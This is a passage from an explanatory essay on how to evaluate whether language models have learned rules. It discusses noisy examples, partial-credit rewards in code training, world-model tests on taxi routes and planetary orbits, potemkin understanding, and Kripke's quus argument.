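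Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, ran a similar test on language models. The models saw ten examples, were told that some might be wrong, and had to write the rule as a Python function. A task counted as solved only if the function got all ten hidden cases right, and the hidden cases contained no errors. These are the results for list functions:

| Wrong examples out of ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
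|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| 1 | 28.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 31.9% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 26.1% | 30.5% |

The effect was less consistent on ciphers. The Caesar cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With one wrong example in ten, GPT-4o's success on this cipher rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 50.0% to 24.3%.

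Li, Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's result on a task, solved or unsolved, was the same with and without noise. In some settings, the success rate didn't change, but only 70% of the tasks had the same result, so the model solved 15% of the tasks only without noise and another 15% only with it. Some of this switching would probably also occur between two runs on clean examples.

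To remedy this, they have the model propose rules from random subsets of the examples as well as from the full set. If one of ten examples is wrong, a random half of the examples leaves it out 50% of the time. The system then keeps the rule that fits the most examples and has the model revise it, much as in hypothesis refinement. With one wrong example in ten, this raised GPT-4o's success on addition in base 8 to 51%. The best other method, in which the model revises its rule using its own feedback, reached 18%.

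Errors in the hidden cases lower the score of a model that has found the right rule. If the tester can't remove them, per-case accuracy is the fairer score. Its ceiling is the share of hidden cases without errors.

### Which score should training reward?

The same choice comes up when developers train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for each problem and learns from the reward each one receives. The common methods compare each program with the others in its group. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the model learns nothing from a hard problem that none of its programs solves. Rewarding the share of tests passed avoids this, and developers still use that reward. *MAS-OPD* (2026), for example, uses it to train teams of models to write code.

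*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on three small models, with everything else the same. GRPO and RLOO, in the table below, are two common training algorithms. The scores are the share of test problems that the trained model solved completely, either in one attempt or in at least one of 16.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-tests reward | One attempt: share-of-tests reward | 16 attempts: all-tests reward | 16 attempts: share-of-tests reward |
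|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first from the share-of-tests reward, but the advantage disappeared during training. The all-tests reward did better in every comparison with 16 attempts, but only by about two points, or roughly eight of the 403 test problems. These results give no reason to expect a lasting gain from partial credit, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

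Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the result to how the share of tests passed ranks incorrect programs. In the list task, for example, a programmer who has found the true rule might ask Python for item 1 of the list, forgetting that Python counts from 0. This program returns the second item and gets none of the five hidden cases right. A program that returns the smallest item gets three right, so it would receive a higher reward, even though the first program is one character away from being correct.

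To see how often this happens, they looked at 392 problems that none of the model's sampled programs had solved, and had another language model compare each program with a correct solution. In 318 of the problems, some programs were close to correct and others took an unproductive approach. In 36.5% of these 318 problems, an unproductive program passed a larger share of the tests than any nearly correct one. The share of tests passed therefore favoured the nearly correct programs more often than not, but it was often misleading.

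As a compromise, Li, Liu and colleagues used the share-of-tests reward for the first third of training and the all-tests reward after that. This did about as well as the all-tests reward alone. *RefineRL* (2026) proposes another compromise, which is to square the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure. A program that fails halfway through then earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, so most of the reward comes from the later tests.

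### What to include in a report

A test of rule induction should publish the following figures, with error bars that count tasks instead of single answers:

1. Per-case accuracy and whole-task success, with a note on whether per-case accuracy averages within each task first or pools all the cases.
2. The number of hidden cases per task. If it varies, the range matters as well as the average.
3. The number of tasks at each level of per-task accuracy, including those with every case wrong. For tests with eight cases per task, this is a table of nine numbers.
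4. Both scores for a trivial method, such as returning the input unchanged, repeating the most common output, or copying the output of the most similar observed example.
5. Separate results for hidden cases that are unlike the observed examples. As the *MIRAGE* results for near and far examples showed, one overall figure can hide a large difference. Where the true rule is available as a program, a search for counterexamples can supply harder cases.

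## What does accuracy on single predictions show about understanding?

People often conclude from a model's accurate predictions on new cases that it has grasped the rule. "Grasped the rule" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it would mean for "take the first item" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is useful on similar inputs | It returns the first item for most lists like those in the test | Accuracy on a random sample of such lists |
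| It behaves as if it followed one rule | It returns the first item even for lists where rival rules give something else | Answers to lists that separate the rivals |
| It represents the rule | Something inside the model stands for "first item" and helps to produce the answers | Experiments on the model's internal activity |

Per-case accuracy directly supports only the claim about usefulness, and only for inputs from the same source as the hidden cases. The other two claims, that the model matches the rule on every input and that it represents the rule, don't imply each other. A stored table of answers for all 100 two-item lists of single digits would match the rule on every list without representing it, and a model can represent a rule but misapply it.

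Accuracy is evidence that a model follows the rule only if the model would probably have done worse without following it. Suppose a tester thinks two possibilities equally likely: the model follows the rule and gets 98% of cases right, or it uses a shortcut that gets 90% right. One right answer raises the probability that it follows the rule from 50% to only 52%, and eight in a row raise it to 66%. If the tester instead picks a case on which the shortcut succeeds only 10% of the time, a single right answer raises the probability to 91%. Reaching 91% with ordinary cases would take about 27 right answers in a row.

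### Performance and competence

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between *competence*, the knowledge behind an ability, and *performance*, how someone uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the mistake is in performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

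Psychologists separate a lack of understanding from other possible causes of failure by removing those other causes. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract could not have been the whole explanation.

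Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. They point out that performance can mislead in both directions, since a student who cheats can pass without competence and a competent student may fail because of anxiety. In their view, researchers readily use the distinction between performance and competence to discount models' successes but rarely to explain their failures.

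One of their examples is close to rule induction: if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? Language models did as well as or better than the average person on puzzles like this, but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers took this as evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without running code.

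A model may also make errors because it has too little computation available. This is probably why GPT-4-turbo could identify linear functions but not apply them in a direct answer. Errors may also occur when one mechanism interferes with another. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that had learned a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), but memorised answers still interfered with their results on new sums, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the method.

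Similarly, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that open models can internally encode new patterns from a prompt but still struggle to use them in a simple task. The best reasoning models they tested could not use new patterns reliably either.

Any failure can be explained away as "only a performance error." The Nim experiment suggests it is reasonable to expect anyone who blames an obstacle to remove it and see whether performance improves.

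### A model of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that predict a taxi's next turn have learned the street map. The map covers Manhattan and has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers used records of real taxi rides to make three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as N or SW. They then trained models from scratch on each set, using 2.9 million routes for the shortest paths and 91 million for the random walks.

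All three final models did well on ordinary tests. The turn to which they gave the highest probability was legal nearly 100% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of the complete routes they produced for new trips were valid, so they also did well on the counterpart of whole-task success. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

The researchers then tested for consistency. If two routes bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns.

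| Training routes | Next turn legal | Consistency (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced at random | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to true routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

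### Why next-turn accuracy missed the fault

A model can predict legal moves without tracking the current position if most positions allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the game Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column can hold up to 1,000 discs, and a model picks a column at random every time. A column can have any of 1,001 heights, and choosing it is illegal only when it is full. In (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all possible positions, no column is full and every choice is legal. The model would score above 99% without using any information about the board.

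Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect accuracy, meaning that it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence, has recovered the whole system. But a nearly perfect model need not have a nearly perfect map, because its few errors may fall in the situations that distinguish one place from another. The test routes also came from the same source as the training routes, so a model trained on shortest paths was seldom tested away from them. Detours took it to places where the patterns it had learned no longer helped.

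The researchers found the same gap in language models tested on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed just one arrangement, but its consistency score was only 0.21 when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and concluded that it does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. The model also uses the map, as they showed by altering the activity to indicate a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the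 change, and it chose it in 8% of trials when the researchers inserted random intersections.

The model made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, where the representations interfere with one another. The interference does the most harm late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, success with forced detours rose from 63% to 72% and the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, although many failures remained.

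For the two models trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the position that reliably at only 13% and 17% of intersections, so the original verdict of an incoherent map seems right for them. Yet all three models had the same next-turn accuracy of nearly 100%, so a score that high is compatible with both a faithful map and hardly any map.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a physical law instead of a map. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those shapes from a law of gravitation, which also applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted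 for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

**F ∝ m₁m₂/r²**

A model that had been using this law should need few examples to learn the new task. But when the researchers provided 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used software to search for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when run on predictions from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

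Next-step accuracy did not reveal this because a planet's next position can be predicted without knowing the forces on it. Its past positions show its elliptical orbit and its speed along that orbit, which are enough to work out where it will be next.

One possible weakness of the test is that a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a model that sees only positions can hardly infer the mass, however well it has understood gravity. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by providing two force values from each test system, which fix the scale. They also ran a version with two bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong. A search for a formula will return something odd whenever the predictions are poor, so the five strange formulas shouldn't count as five laws inside the model. The experiment mainly shows that the model had not learned anything from which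 it could easily derive Newton's law.

Models of this kind may still be able to learn the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network used here, learn a Newtonian model if their design favours a few general properties, such as smoothness in space and reliance on the recent past. The amount of history the network is given also affects which model it learns.

### Exam questions for people and for models

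An exam usually includes only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why passing one can still show that a student understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and good questions catch all of them. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

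The paper represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each use of the concept 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that rules out every incorrect interpretation people actually hold, because each one disagrees with *f*\* on at least one question. A keystone can test a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

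The list task shows how a keystone can fail. If people only ever confuse "take the first item" with "take the smallest item", the question [8, 2] is a keystone, because anyone who answers 8 must have the right rule. But the clumsy rule from the opening section also gives 8, so if a model can use that rule, answering 8 doesn't show that it has the right one. The ConceptARC rules about the numbers that stand for colours suggest that models sometimes use rules that wouldn't occur to people.

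Mancoridis and colleagues call a model's understanding *potemkin*, after the sham villages, if the model answers a keystone correctly but has the concept wrong. They used definitions as keystones and asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then counted how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

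| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published classification rate is twice the error rate, so 1 corresponds to guessing. The researchers also asked models, in a separate query, to judge examples the models had written. On average the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 32%.

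A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study never measured how often this happens. It also says the scaling makes the rates look worse, but it wrongly halves all three when the paper had doubled only the first. The lack of a human rate is the more serious problem, because the argument depends on people who can define a concept also being able to use it. The paper supports this only with examples of mistakes that it says such people would not make. Requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition made the keystone more demanding, but the models that passed did only slightly better on further questions.

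Some of the failures may also be slips in execution. In the paper's main illustration, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't. Since it can state the rule and spot the violation, it seems to have more trouble writing to a rhyme scheme than understanding one.

Newer models still contradict themselves. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can also behave as if it followed one rule when that rule is wrong. On medical questions, the more consistent models repeated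 more of the mistakes that doctors had identified.

### How people compare

In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 95 people ten puzzles each from a set of 40 ARC grid puzzles. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. On average, 83.8% of those who tried a puzzle solved it, but only 38.1% solved the hardest one. Participants also wrote a description of each rule, in about 20 words, and did worse on puzzles that took longer to describe.

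The study used only puzzles with a single hidden grid, so each success by a participant was a single correct prediction. The best program from an ARC contest solved 57.5% of the same puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its programmer had written by hand. Few people would credit it with more than half of a person's understanding. A correct grid is more convincing evidence of understanding when it comes from a person because we have background knowledge about how people solve puzzles, and this knowledge does not automatically apply to a program.

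It would be unfair, though, to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions dismissing people's mistakes as performance errors while counting models' mistakes as evidence against their competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the bias behind this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability.

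Relying on similar cases doesn't show ignorance either. Someone who wants 7 × 16 may remember that 7 × 15 is 105 and add 7, which is a good use of multiplication. This becomes a problem only if the person has no other method and knows no nearby product.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model which adds correctly by a method no human uses is still competent at addition, provided that the method is general. Their argument defends a different way of reaching the same outputs. A rule that fits the examples but gives different outputs elsewhere has to be defended on other grounds, such as that the examples didn't rule it out. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't make the rule useful to someone who wanted the intended one.

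Understanding may also come in degrees. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller taxi model through training and found that it learned which moves were legal and which direction the destination lay in before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. At that stage, the question of whether it "had the map" would have had no good yes-or-no answer. The same is true of a person who has worked out most of the rules of a card game but not what happens in a tie.

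### Why no record of answers fixes one rule

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, gave an argument that applies to any test based on answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant *quus*:

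**x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise**

All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If the person had meant quus, the right answer now would be 5.

The opening section made a similar point about learners, for whom the examples never settle the rule, whereas Kripke asks about the rule someone is already following. The fact that the person would have said 125 if asked doesn't settle which rule that is, because people are also inclined to make mistakes. If whatever they would say defined their rule, none of their answers could be wrong. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) looks for a solution in the norms of language, where a word's meaning determines how people ought to use it, which can differ from how they do use it.

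According to the 2026 paper, a model built only on a finite number of past uses of words can't capture meaning. But people also learn words from a finite number of uses, so the argument doesn't by itself show that people understand something models don't.

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that which rule is simplest depends on the terms one starts with, so we can't rule out quus just because it seems needlessly complicated. He called something *grue* if it is green and people first examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" seems more complicated only because its definition uses "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need both of them, and a date, to define "green".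 A model that reads colours as numbers also starts with different terms from a person who sees them, so a different rule may be simplest for it.

A tester can still rule out quus by asking for 68 plus 57, but no set of questions rules out every rival rule. The tester has to decide which rules the system might plausibly be following and choose questions on which those rules give different answers.

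The argument also makes it harder to dismiss wrong answers as performance errors. To call an answer a slip, a tester must already have a view about which rule the model was following. The taxi model's illegal turns could have come from a bad map or from a good map that the model used incorrectly. Beckmann and colleagues could tell which was more likely only because they examined and changed the model's internals.
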